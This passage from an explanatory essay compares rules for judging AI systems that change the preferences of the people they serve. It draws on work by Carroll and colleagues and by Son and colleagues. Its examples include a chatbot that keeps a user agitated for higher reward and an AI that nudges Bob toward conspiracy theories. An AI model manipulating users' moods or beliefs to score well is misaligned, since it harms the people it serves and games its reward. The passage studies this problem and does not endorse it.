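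Judging by the **state the person would be in without the AI** allows for ordinary changes of mind, but the AI can't aim to improve on them. In the example, the chatbot lets the agitation last three turns when it could have ended it in one. The rule also doesn't help the poet, whose ambition would have persisted without the assistant.

Choosing **one state in advance** gives the most attractive result here, but someone has to decide that the calm user's judgement is the right one. An agitated person may have a good reason to be upset and may not want to be soothed. Carroll and colleagues say that passing conditions such as hunger generally shouldn't count as a change in what a person values, which would support discounting some moods. But they doubt that any reward-learning method can reliably separate passing conditions from values, because a person's choices reflect both.

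Son and colleagues' method gives the most weight to recent comparisons. They describe their position as a mixture because it favors present preferences over past ones, but the finished model doesn't change, so its future users will be dealing with preferences from their past.

Other rules restrict what the AI may do instead of choosing which of the person's states to judge it by. Developers could forbid any policy that alters how the person's state would have developed. That would prevent manipulation, but also much of what a tutor or therapist is for, and in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues give, it permits only inaction. They propose a less strict rule that allows influence if, in every state they could reach, the person would judge the policy at least as good as doing nothing. When those judgments conflict sharply, as Bob's do, this rule also permits only inaction.

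Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better formula exists. In their example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is energetic, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores and the effects of the AI's actions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would accept the nudges and reject the conspiracy theories, but any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat the two cases alike.

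The same is true of the ten-turn example. If we replace "calm" with "bored" and "agitated" with "absorbed", it describes a tutor who spends one dull turn explaining the basics so that a student can enjoy the next nine. The tutor also earns a total of 18 instead of 10.
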